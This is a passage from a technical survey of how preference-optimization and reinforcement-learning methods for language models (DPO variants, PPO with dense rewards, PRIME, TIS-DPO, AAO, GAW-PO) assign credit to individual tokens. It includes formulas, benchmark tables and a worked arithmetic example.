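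This value can't be negative, and it grows as the model moves away from the reference, whether its answers get better or worse. Sampling only from the 32 most likely tokens, as Liu and colleagues did, changes it slightly. The rising curve therefore shows that the model is still drifting from the reference, and isn't the model's estimate of the quality of its answers.

Rafailov and colleagues also derive the average implicit reward for text that the reference model writes. It is $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. The sign of the average therefore depends on which model wrote the text, so zero is not a natural boundary between good and bad tokens. Comparing two tokens in the same context avoids this problem, as at position 11 of the pens pair.

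Credit can also end up on formatting, such as the punctuation in Fodeh and colleagues' structured records. They measured gradients, not implicit rewards, but the gradients produce those rewards during training.

### Implicit rewards in reinforcement learning

The usual method for training on a reward model's scores is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It clips its updates in the same way as GRPO, but it also trains a second network to predict the remaining reward after each token. A token's advantage depends on how the outcome compares with that prediction. Common implementations assign the reward model's score to the last token, so without a dense reward, earlier tokens receive only the penalty for leaving the reference model.

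Zhong and colleagues take this extra signal from DPO. They train one model with DPO on preference pairs, then use PPO to train another, giving each token the reward

$$\beta_1\, \ell_t(\pi_{\text{dpo}}) - \beta_2\, \ell_t(\pi_\theta)$$

Here $\ell_t(\pi)$ is the token's log-probability under the model $\pi$ minus its log-probability under the reference model. The model trained with DPO is $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the one that PPO is training. The last token also receives the score of a small reward model. The DPO rewards are added to that score, so they change the answer's total reward. In one variant, Zhong and colleagues restore the total by subtracting the sum of the DPO rewards from the last token's reward. The table shows win rates for Llama-3-8B, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

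| Placement of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| DPO rewards at every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| The same rewards, moved to the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| The same rewards, moved to the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| DPO rewards at every token, total restored | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The second and fourth rows make a better comparison than standard PPO, which used a different and larger reward model. They have the same total reward and differ only in its placement, which made a difference of about 6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7 on Arena-Hard. Restoring the total made little difference, so most of the benefit came from the timing of the rewards. But the experiment doesn't show that the DPO rewards landed on the right tokens, because Zhong and colleagues did not try spreading the same total evenly across the tokens.

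### Sharing out a reward model's score

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) includes a comparison in which the score is spread evenly across tokens. Its own method uses the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the internal vector behind the score. The method averages these weights in the last layer, rescales them to sum to one, and gives each token that share of the score. Each answer's total reward stays the same, so the expected reward of every policy is unchanged, and so is the best policy.

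| Task | Score at the end | Even spread | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

The figures are average rewards during training, with 95% intervals. In dialogue, the even spread achieved 0.66 points of the 0.77-point gain, even though it carries no information about which tokens matter. It also kept training stable on long film reviews, where the end-of-answer reward often failed. Attention clearly helped further on film reviews, but a dense reward seems able to help without assigning credit correctly. On AlpacaEval 2, a language model preferred the attention-trained dialogue model to the one trained on end-of-answer rewards 69.3% of the time. Chan and colleagues report no such comparison with the even spread.

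Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the score. If the wrong pens solution scores −2, its correct multiplication gets a negative reward too. *RED* (2024) avoids this by giving each token the change in the reward model's score when that token is added, which can be positive or negative. These changes add up to the final score minus the score of the empty answer.

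### Updating the rewards during training

A fixed reward becomes easier to exploit as the model learns to write answers unlike those the reward was trained on. PRIME, the method in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), therefore keeps updating an implicit reward model during reinforcement learning, using only the policy's own rollouts and a label for each final result. Each token's score is its log-ratio under the reward model. Wang and colleagues explain that a token's advantage combines these log-ratios with the outcome reward, using the average of the other rollouts in the group as a baseline. Because the log-ratios are added to the outcome reward, the total reward is not preserved.

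Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, the model trained with PRIME scored 15.1% higher on average than the supervised fine-tuned model across several reasoning tests. This gain includes the effect of reinforcement learning, so it can't be credited to the dense rewards alone. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the same construction to agents, assigning rewards to whole actions instead of tokens.

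### Reward-model gradients

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, start from GRPO, where every token of a rollout has the same advantage $A$. A backward pass through a frozen reward model estimates how the score would change if each token were replaced by an alternative. Combining these estimates with the policy's probabilities gives a number $d_t$, which is positive if making the written token more likely should raise the score. For a rollout of $T$ tokens, each token then receives

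$$A\,w_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A d_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. The weights average one, so the total advantage over the rollout is preserved.

| Starting model | GRPO win rate (%) | With token weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.4 | 49.6 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.8 | 73.7 ± 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 9.7 | 12.6 ± 0.9 |
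| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.6 | 27.1 ± 1.3 |

These are AlpacaEval win rates without length correction, and the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs. The gain for Qwen3-14B-Instruct is too small to distinguish from noise. The method added 5.7–9.1% to the computing time.

For Qwen3-14B-Base, Hu and colleagues also shuffled the weights among the tokens of each rollout. The win rate fell to 32.6%, below ordinary GRPO, so the large gain in this setting depended on which tokens received the weight. Of the experiments described here, this one gives the most direct evidence that a signal learned from whole-answer preferences can identify useful tokens. *RED* reached only 13.2% in the same setting, so not every such signal does.

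The weights can't reverse the direction of an update. In the earlier GRPO example, every token of the wrong pens solution had an advantage of −1.73. Hu and colleagues' main setting keeps each weight between 0.25 and 4, so the weighted advantage would still be −0.43 or lower for each token of the correct "3 × 4 = 12", and could be as low as −6.92 for the faulty 16.

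## How do token-weighted versions of DPO decide which tokens matter?

Token-weighted versions of DPO multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight before summing, so that some tokens count more than others. The preference label applies only to whole answers, so the weights must come from another source. Researchers have derived them from pairs of contrasting models, hidden states, gradients, a judge model's attention and the implicit rewards that form during training.

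### The weighted margin

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, give a general form that covers most of these methods. Let $q_t$ be the log-ratio of a single token and $\omega_t$ its weight. Then

$$m_\omega = \sum_t \omega_{w,t}\, q_{w,t} - \sum_t \omega_{l,t}\, q_{l,t}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta m_\omega)$$

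Plain DPO sets every weight to one. If training treats the weights as constants, a token in the shared prefix has the net coefficient

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_\omega)\,(\omega_{w,t} - \omega_{l,t})$$

The shared prefix therefore still cancels if each of its tokens has the same weight in both answers, which happens when a weight depends only on the token and the text before it. The weights usually differ when they also depend on which answer won, on later text, or on a total for the whole answer.

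Two methods for reducing DPO's bias towards long answers differ in whether a shared prefix still cancels. LD-DPO gives a smaller weight to tokens beyond the length of the shorter answer. A shared prefix never extends that far, so it still cancels. SamPO counts only a random sample of the longer answer's tokens, so that both answers contribute equally many. With answers of 100 and 150 tokens, a prefix token is left out of the longer answer's sample a third of the time, and the shorter answer's gradient on that token is then not cancelled.

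### TDPO adds a penalty but does not rank tokens

Despite its name, Token-level Direct Preference Optimization (TDPO) keeps a weight of one on every log-ratio. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, add a term that measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the reference model at each position:

$$D(y) = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

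$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta m - \alpha\beta\,[D(y_l) - D(y_w)]\big)$$

In the first version, $\alpha$ is one and the two divergences are identical on a shared prefix, so they cancel. The second version treats $D(y_w)$ as a constant when computing the gradient, so the prefix part of $D(y_l)$ no longer cancels and pulls the model's predictions on the prefix back towards the reference model. This counteracts the drift through shared parameters, whether the drift was good or bad.

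In a dialogue test with Pythia-2.8B, the second version of TDPO reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for DPO, and gave more varied answers. Later comparisons have been less favourable. *TGDPO* (2025), which uses an existing token-level reward to guide DPO, reports that TDPO performed very close to plain DPO on three tests of general requests.

### Critical-token DPO

*Critical Tokens Matter* starts with a clear definition of a critical token, but applying it takes a lot of computation. The researchers sampled 64 continuations after every token in a wrong solution. The critical token is the first one after which no continuation is right, provided that fewer than 5% are right after each later token. They found such a token in 199 of 200 wrong solutions. In one solution it was the word "owed", and replacing it with an alternative such as "paid" made a correct answer much more likely.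 When the researchers barred the model from choosing the critical token, about 30% of single attempts succeeded.

This search needed about 581,000 extra tokens per solution on GSM8K. For training, the researchers therefore used a cheaper estimate. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem, then fine-tuned a positive model on correct solutions and a negative model on common wrong ones. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the two models' probabilities after the same context, each token of a rejected solution gets a score

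$$s_t = \frac{p^+(y_t)^2 / p^-(y_t)}{\sum_v p^+(v)^2 / p^-(v)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. A low score marks a token that the negative model favours and the positive model avoids. The weight is $1 - s_t$ in the rejected answer and one throughout the preferred answer, which leaves a net weight of $s_t$ on a shared-prefix token.

The researchers report that this estimate takes 0.002% of the computation needed for the full search, but that figure leaves out the 64 sampled solutions per problem. If a solution has about 100 tokens, including them raises the figure to about 1%, which is still a large saving.

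The table gives accuracy averaged over Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-math-7B. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.0 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 70.5 | 29.4 |
| DPO with fine-tuning term | 75.4 | 32.3 |
| Critical-token DPO | 77.2 | 33.4 |

The third row is the fairer baseline, because a fine-tuning term also pushes up the probability of the shared prefix. Critical-token DPO beat that baseline by 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH500. The token scores may not account for all of this gain, because the researchers doubled the learning rate to make up for the smaller weights on rejected tokens, which also doubled the push on preferred tokens.

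### TIS-DPO

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, also contrast two models, but they weight the tokens of both answers. They argue that DPO would work best on data in which every token had the same expected reward, and they derive the weights as a correction for real data that lacks this property. The weight is

$$\omega_t = \exp\left(\pm\,\text{clip}\Big(\log \frac{p^+(y_t)}{p^-(y_t)},\ -0.5,\ 1.5\Big)\right)$$

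with a plus sign for the preferred answer and a minus sign for the rejected one. Good tokens therefore count for more in preferred answers, and bad tokens count for more in rejected ones.

The two models were built in three ways. The first needs no extra training because it gives one model two prompts, such as "You are a harmless Assistant" and its opposite. The second fine-tunes one copy on preferred answers and another on rejected answers. The third trains one copy with DPO on the original pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. In each case, the main model then trains for one epoch on the weighted loss, which also includes a weighted version of TDPO's divergence term.

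TIS-DPO gives a shared-prefix token a net weight of $e^r - e^{-r}$, where $r$ is the clipped log-ratio. The token becomes more likely if the positive model assigns it a higher probability than the negative model does, and less likely if it assigns a lower one. So TIS-DPO can reward or penalise a shared opening according to its estimated quality. But if the two models were trained with DPO, the estimate for the prefix comes from other pairs or from drift.

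The following results are for LLaMA2-7B trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the answers to harmful requests, and GPT-4 compared answers with the DPO model's.

| Method | Safe answers (%) | Win rate against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | – |
| TIS-DPO, two prompts | 75.9 | 49.4 |
| TIS-DPO, two fine-tuned models | 89.6 | 66.7 |
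| TIS-DPO, two DPO models | 96.7 | 79.3 |

The prompts worked much better on answers the model had written itself, raising the share of safe answers from 49.8% to 68.3%.

Liu and colleagues also tried random weights, and the share of safe answers fell to 21%. This is a weak control because they describe the weights as random numbers between −0.5 and 1.5, so about a quarter would have been negative and pushed tokens in the wrong direction. Equal weights gave 74.9%, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing tokens. The method also changes the balance between the two answers, since a preferred token's weight can reach 4.48 and a rejected token's only 1.65. Shuffling the weights within each answer would show how much the choice of tokens matters. Liu and colleagues also report that the preferred answers' reward rose during training on summaries, whereas under DPO it fell. Their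 reward includes the token weights, so its rise doesn't prove that the answers became more likely.

### Both methods on the pens example

Suppose a positive and a negative model assign the probabilities below to three tokens of the rejected pens solution, and that each token has only one alternative, which has the remaining probability.

| Token in the rejected answer | Positive model | Negative model | Critical-token weight | TIS-DPO weight |
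|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, position 5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| 16, position 11 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| 16, position 16 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 1.03 |

Critical-token DPO puts nearly the full penalty on the faulty sum and very little on the copied result at position 16. TIS-DPO gives the two much closer weights. Without clipping, the faulty 16 would have a weight of 30.

The methods also treat the correct multiplication differently. Under critical-token DPO, the 12 at position 5 has a weight of 1 in the preferred answer and 0.005 in the rejected one, a net weight of +0.995, so the method trains the shared prefix almost as supervised fine-tuning would. Under TIS-DPO, the net weight is only +0.02.

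### Hidden states and gradient size

Li and colleagues' method, OTPO, gives more weight to tokens that have close counterparts in the other answer. To find these counterparts, it measures the distance between the last-layer hidden states of each token in the preferred answer and each token in the rejected one. It then uses optimal transport to match the tokens of the two answers at the lowest total distance, with penalties that keep the weights from becoming too uneven. Finally, it rescales the weights so that each answer's total equals the length of the shorter answer.

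The reasoning resembles a majority vote. If two differently worded answers both state the capital of France, that statement is probably more relevant than the remarks around it. The same rule is unhelpful when the answers are nearly identical. In the pens pair, the prefix tokens have distance zero and get the most weight, but their effects in the two answers largely cancel. The tokens 14 and 16, which determine the label, have less similar hidden states and so tend to get less weight.

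On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, OTPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 48.1% to 53.4%. Giving both answers the same total weight, without matching tokens, already gave 52.6%, so using hidden states to match tokens added only about 0.8 points. OTPO's uncorrected win rate was lower than DPO's (47.6% compared with 51.5%) because its answers were shorter.

TI-DPO, from *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), uses gradient size to estimate how strongly each token affects the model's output. It mixes these scores with a bell-shaped prior and adds a triplet loss to the weighted DPO loss. The paper includes a proof that TI-DPO's expected loss is lower than DPO's under certain assumptions, but because the two losses are different, this doesn't imply that TI-DPO produces better answers.

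### A judge model's attention

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives token weights from a model's attention when it compares the two answers. The reference model receives both answers in one prompt, without the preference label, and outputs a single letter to indicate the better one. The method records the last layer's attention to each answer token as the model outputs this letter, averaged over the layer's attention heads. It then repeats the comparison with the answers swapped and averages the results.

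Language models tend to attend heavily to the first token of a text, whatever that token is, so the method resets its weight to the average. It rescales the others so that the attention shares $a_t$ add up to one within each answer. The final weight is $\omega_t = |y|\,a_t$, which averages one. Training then runs as in DPO, with these weights fixed. The method needs two extra forward passes per pair but no additional trained model.

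The tokens with the largest average weights included "Yes", "No", "True" and "False", along with pieces of negations such as "doesn". Answers could plausibly differ in quality at these tokens. Tokens in a shared prefix can still get different weights in the two answers, because their shares of attention depend on the rest of each answer. For example, if the 12 in the pens solution receives 3% of the preferred answer's attention and 2% of the rejected answer's, its weights are 0.51 and 0.34, and training pushes its probability up slightly.

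The table compares the method with DPO. MT-Bench is a set of conversations for which a language model scores the answers out of ten.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval, length-corrected (%) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | DPO | 22.9 | 6.54 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Attention weights | 21.6 | 6.52 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 49.0 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
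| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Attention weights | 60.8 | 7.19 | 52.1 |

Each model gained about 11 points on one of the two win rates and lost slightly on the other, and the models gained on different tests. This makes it hard to say what the attention weights improve. (The paper's introduction gives a gain of 1.41 on MT-Bench over the untrained Instruct model, but the scores in its results amount to 0.41.)

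Huang and colleagues also asked the model to split each answer into parts and rate each part's importance from 1 to 5. The model often failed to reproduce its own text accurately, which left only about 10,000 of the 60,000 training pairs. Training on these for five epochs still gave 61.4% on Arena-Hard, higher than DPO or attention weights, but gave lower scores than attention weights on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Weights for individual tokens may not always be better than weights for longer passages.

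In the same experiments, TDPO and TI-DPO barely improved on the untrained models. Huang and colleagues used carefully tuned settings from earlier work for most competing methods, but not for these two or OTPO, so their poor results may be partly due to their settings.

### Weights that change during training

All the weights described so far are fixed before the main training begins or follow a fixed rule. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) argue in *Se-DPO* that fixed weights become outdated because the tokens with the largest implicit rewards keep changing. When they followed 200 samples through DPO training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, only 56% of the top tokens were the same early and late in training. In a separate run with their own method, 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by learned weight early in training were also in the final top fifth. Random selection would give 20%, so the early weights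 were fairly poor predictors of the final ones.

Their formula for the weights comes from a noise argument. Suppose each implicit reward $\hat r_t$ is a true reward $r_t^*$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The weights that minimise the noise in the total, for a fixed amount of signal, satisfy

$$\omega_t \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

A token with the same true reward as another but twice the noise variance thus gets half the weight. Neither quantity is observable. Zhao and colleagues use $|\hat r_t|$ for the size of the reward and the reference model's entropy $H_t$, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, for the noise. A network with 16 hidden units turns these two numbers into a raw weight $f$:

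$$\omega_t = \frac{f(|\hat r_t|, H_t)}{\text{mean}_{t'}\, f(|\hat r_{t'}|, H_{t'})}$$

Training uses plain DPO for roughly the first 4% of steps because the implicit rewards are still close to zero. After that, every step computes new weights from the current batch, and the weighted loss updates both the language model and the small network. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 103.7 minutes instead of 97.1, about 7% longer.

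A shared-prefix token has the same raw weight in both answers, but dividing by each answer's mean can make the final weights unequal. Suppose the raw weight grows with $|\hat r_t|$ and training has made the faulty 16 much less likely. The 16 then raises the rejected answer's mean, which lowers the weights of the other tokens in that answer. The shared prefix therefore has more weight in the preferred answer than in the rejected one, so the net effect of the update is to make the prefix more likely.

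These results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Length-corrected (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8 | 38.2 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Weights frozen after warm-up | 41.2 | – | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 47.4 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

The gains on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are large, but so is the drop on MT-Bench. In a second run, which used a different reward model to choose the training pairs, the MT-Bench score fell from 8.0 to 7.4. The trained model scored 9.6 for writing but only 4.5 for reasoning and 3.9 for mathematics. Zhao and colleagues leave this trade-off for later work, but it is a serious concern for anyone who wants to use the method on reasoning data.

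The comparison with frozen weights is also weaker evidence for updating them than it seems, because Zhao and colleagues froze the weights after the first 4% of training, when the implicit rewards were mostly noise. A better test would use fixed weights from a completed DPO run.

Their explanation of the weights also conflicts with their own solution. They describe a large weight as permission to move further from the reference model at that token. But if $\beta_t$ is the penalty at position $t$, their solution makes the token's reward $\beta_t$ times its log-ratio, so the weight in the margin should be $\beta_t/\beta$. They use the inverse. Huang and colleagues instead interpret a larger weight as a stricter penalty, which is consistent with the algebra. This doesn't affect the measured results, since the loss is the same under either interpretation.

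### Noisy labels

PORT uses token weights to limit the damage from wrong preference labels. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, show that if a label may be wrong, the tokens with the largest gradients can do the most harm and should have smaller weights. Measuring those gradients would be expensive, so they substitute a comparison of probabilities. Let $F$ be the fraction of tokens in the batch that are less likely than a given token. The weight at position $t$, in their main settings, is

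$$\omega_t = 1.5\,\exp\big(-0.3\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})\big)$$

(A figure caption in the paper omits the minus sign, which would reverse the intended effect.) Both answers use the same weight at each position, so a shared prefix still cancels exactly.

Suppose that 14 is more likely than half the tokens in the batch and 16 is more likely than 5% of them. The weight at position 11 is 1.72 with the correct label and 1.31 if the labels are swapped, so the wrong label has about a quarter less effect there. PORT also compares tokens by position, so if one solution contains an extra word, the answers are no longer aligned and PORT compares unrelated tokens from there on.

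Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with preference data, and trained LLaMA2-7B. The win rate was 56.8% for DPO, 64.8% for the best competing method, which selects training pairs, and 67.6% for PORT. On Qwen3-4B, PORT and the selection method were practically tied. None of the competing methods weighted tokens, so the results don't show whether PORT handles noise better than, say, TIS-DPO. Some of the gain may also come from the factor of 1.5, which acts like a larger beta. (One of the baselines, "cDPO", is conservative DPO. *Critical Tokens Matter* uses the same abbreviation for critical-token DPO.)

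### Decisive, surprising or influential?

These methods measure different things. A token may decide the preference label, be hard for the model to predict, or influence the rest of the output, and in the pens example these properties don't all belong to the same token. If a checker reads only the last number, the copied 16 at position 16 decides the label, even though it is easy to predict. The 16 at position 11 is harder to predict and has more influence on what follows.

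*Critical Tokens Matter* compared critical tokens, which are chosen for their influence on the outcome, with the tokens that human annotators had marked as errors. The two differed in 65% of wrong GSM8K solutions and 87% of wrong MATH solutions. On GSM8K, the critical token came before the marked error in 33 cases and after it in 32. An earlier critical token may commit the solution to a bad approach before it contains a false statement. If the critical token comes later, the model may still have been able to notice and correct the error. Some of the disagreement is probably sampling noise. If 3% of continuations from a token succeed, all 64 sampled continuations will still fail about one time in seven.

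A token's influence also depends on which output one measures. Huang and colleagues describe TI-DPO's gradient scores as reflecting each token's effect on the model's top prediction at the last position. Both answers in the pens example end with a full stop, and the model's prediction after it may hardly depend on whether the sum was 14 or 16. A token that makes the whole solution wrong could therefore get a low score.

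Surprise is also ambiguous because the probabilities alone can't show whether the label or the model is wrong. If a model predicts that 12 + 2 is 16, the correct label contradicts its prediction, and PORT reduces the weight at position 11 as if the label were suspect. DPO's own factor, which weights the whole pair, is instead largest when the model ranks the answers wrongly.

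## Does protecting content common to both answers improve training?

Halving the penalty on every rejected token can keep a DPO run from collapsing. Choosing which rejected tokens to protect seems to improve results further, but most of the evidence comes from one research team's coding tests. Two methods are based on the overlap between answers. Ambiguity Awareness Optimization (AAO) gives less weight to tokens that have a close match in the other answer, the opposite of OTPO's rule. GAW-PO weakens the penalty on a rejected token when lowering that token's probability would also make the preferred answer less likely.

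### AAO matches tokens without their context

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* that a token in both answers receives opposing signals, which slow training and blur the contrast between the answers. They also note that when the two contexts are similar, the gradients nearly cancel, so the common token hardly affects the update. This suggests a milder problem, since setting the token's weight to zero would then change little. A shared suffix does harm when the contexts differ and the gradients don't cancel. Li and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of these gradients to future work.

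AAO starts from each token's embedding, a vector that the model stores for the token and that doesn't depend on context. It computes the cosine between this embedding and that of every token in the other answer, and keeps the highest value, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the similarity score $S$. Two thresholds, $a > b$, then determine the token's weight:

$$\omega = \begin{cases} (1-S)^2 & \text{if } S > a \\ 1 & \text{if } b \le S \le a \\ 1+S & \text{if } S < b \end{cases}$$

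A small network learns the thresholds during training. (The printed formula for $S$ rescales each token's similarities separately, which would give every token a score of one and a weight of zero. The accompanying text describes rescaling over all pairs of tokens, which avoids this.)

An exact match has a score of 1 and therefore a weight of 0. This makes no difference on the shared prefix, because plain DPO's upward and downward updates already cancel there. On the shared suffix, it removes both updates, so the suffix can no longer lower the preferred answer's probability.

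AAO can leave a mistake unpenalised because it looks for a match anywhere in the other answer. Suppose the rejected pens solution is "3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 4 = 16. The answer is 16." The mistake is adding 4 instead of 2. But the preferred solution also contains a 4, in "3 × 4", so the wrong 4 has a perfect match and gets no penalty. The penalty falls on 16, which is the correct sum of 12 and 4. *GAW-PO* criticises AAO with a similar arithmetic example.

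The method can also give near matches the wrong weight. In the original pens pair, 14 and 16 are both two-digit numbers and probably have similar embeddings. If their score were 0.7 and the upper threshold 0.6, the tokens that decide the label would have a weight of only 0.09. The bonus for distinctive tokens is also odd, because a token that resembles nothing in the other answer has a weight of 1, while one with a score just below a lower threshold of 0.3 has a weight of almost 1.3.

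AAO nevertheless did well in its developers' own tests. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning. Llama Guard again judged the answers to harmful requests.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench | Harmless answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.5 | 26.0 | 7.36 | 83.1 |
| DPO with random weights | 19.1 | 25.4 | 7.11 | 83.4 |
| TIS-DPO | 26.8 | 27.8 | 7.40 | 87.9 |
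| AAO | 28.4 | 41.0 | 7.52 | 91.3 |

The token weights may not be responsible for all of the 15-point gain on Arena-Hard. AAO also adds an auxiliary loss that includes the negative log-likelihood of the preferred answer. As written, this term contains no token weights, so it works like an added fine-tuning term. Li and colleagues got the best results with the full auxiliary loss, but they don't say whether the runs with random weights included it. A run with equal weights and the same auxiliary loss would have been a better control.

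### How GAW-PO computes its weights

GAW-PO compares gradients instead of embeddings, so the context of each token counts. The more closely a rejected token's gradient aligns with the preferred answer's, the smaller its penalty. (NTHR applies a similar idea to GRPO.)

Computing a separate gradient for every token over all seven billion parameters would take too many computing resources, so the researchers measure gradients in a smaller space. They use singular value decomposition to split each of the model's linear layers into its 64 strongest components and a frozen remainder. This leaves the model's output unchanged but reduces the gradient to about 160 million entries. The components form a low-rank adapter that the researchers use only to measure gradients. The later preference training updates the full model.

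With the probe in place, they compute a direction for each preferred answer:

$$g^+ = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{2(1-p_i)}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of token $i$ and $p_i$ is that token's probability. A token that the model predicts with 99% probability has a very small gradient, so the formula multiplies it by 50. At 50% probability the factor is 1. Without this correction, a few surprising tokens would dominate the sum. Averaging $g^+$ over the whole dataset gives a global direction as well.

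Each rejected token, with gradient $g_t$, then gets a score and a weight:

$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t, g^+_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t, g^+_{\text{global}}\rangle\big), \qquad \omega_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

A token is protected if its gradient aligns with either direction, because the weight uses the larger inner product. Forward-mode differentiation gives the inner products of all the tokens with one direction in a single pass, so there is no need to store the token gradients. Training then proceeds as in DPO, with these fixed weights on the rejected tokens and a weight of one on every preferred token.

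Computing the weights for about 209,000 pairs took roughly 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run. The first run therefore uses about two and a half times as much compute as plain DPO, but later runs on the same data can reuse the weights.

### What the formula does to shared tokens

The normalised score lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between $\sigma(-1)$ and $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.27 and 0.73. Even the most harmful token in a rejected answer therefore receives at most 73% of its DPO penalty. The average weight was 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the total penalty on the rejected answer.

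Because preferred tokens keep a weight of one, the net coefficient of a shared-prefix token is proportional to $1-\omega_t$. Each such token therefore gets an upward push of 27% to 73% of a preferred token's normal coefficient. In the pens example with $\beta = 0.1$ and average weights, each prefix token's coefficient would start at about +0.026. GAW-PO thus adds a helpful signal on the prefix, assuming the opening is correct, rather than removing a harmful one.

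The same thing is easier to see if every rejected token has the same weight $\omega$. With $s(y)$ again for an answer's log-ratio to the reference model,

$$s(y_w) - \omega\, s(y_l) = \omega\, m + (1-\omega)\, s(y_w)$$

With a weight of 0.489, this is about half the ordinary DPO margin plus half the preferred answer's log-ratio. It is exactly DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.489.

The smaller penalty also helps on the shared suffix. In the earlier worked example with 45 suffix tokens, any weight below 0.5 would give each suffix token a net gain instead of a net fall.

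The gradients also distinguish between tokens, though not perfectly. For a shared-prefix token, the preferred direction includes that same token's own gradient, which raises its score and lowers its weight. At the first differing token, the inner product of the two tokens' gradients with respect to the logits is

$$\sum_v p_v^2 - p_+ - p_-$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens. When the model gives 14 a probability of 0.9 and 16 a probability of 0.02, this comes to about −0.11, so the faulty 16 tends to get a weight above 0.5. But if the model gives some third number a probability of 0.98 and both 14 and 16 only 0.01, the result is +0.94. Both gradients then mainly lower the third number, and GAW-PO would tend to protect the wrong answer. (The probe measures gradients inside the network, which can change the sign in either case.)

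Three example answers in *GAW-PO* show the intended behaviour. A marker that opens a code block got a high weight in an answer whose prompt forbade any text besides the data, and a low weight in an answer whose prompt didn't. In a chemistry answer, "acid" got a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong. Three chosen examples don't show how often tokens get the right weights.

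### The 11-benchmark comparison

The researchers trained OLMo 3 7B, starting from its supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, with GAW-PO and seven other methods. A program can check the answers to all the tests. The table shows the average score over 11 tests, along with four of the individual scores. BBH is a set of reasoning tasks, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

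| Method | Average (%) | BBH | LiveCodeBench | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.86 | 44.40 | 20.30 | 67.70 | 31.47 |
| DPO | 41.02 | 45.45 | 21.36 | 68.69 | 33.26 |
| IPO | 40.66 | 45.37 | 20.72 | 68.07 | 31.99 |
| KTO | 40.29 | 45.12 | 20.72 | 67.77 | 31.92 |
| SimPO | 40.63 | 45.50 | 21.13 | 68.61 | 32.14 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | 45.33 | 21.88 | 69.41 | 34.08 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 | 45.13 | 21.24 | 69.30 | 31.55 |
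| AAO | 40.52 | 44.87 | 20.92 | 68.59 | 30.88 |
| GAW-PO | 41.99 | 49.81 | 24.78 | 70.35 | 29.76 |

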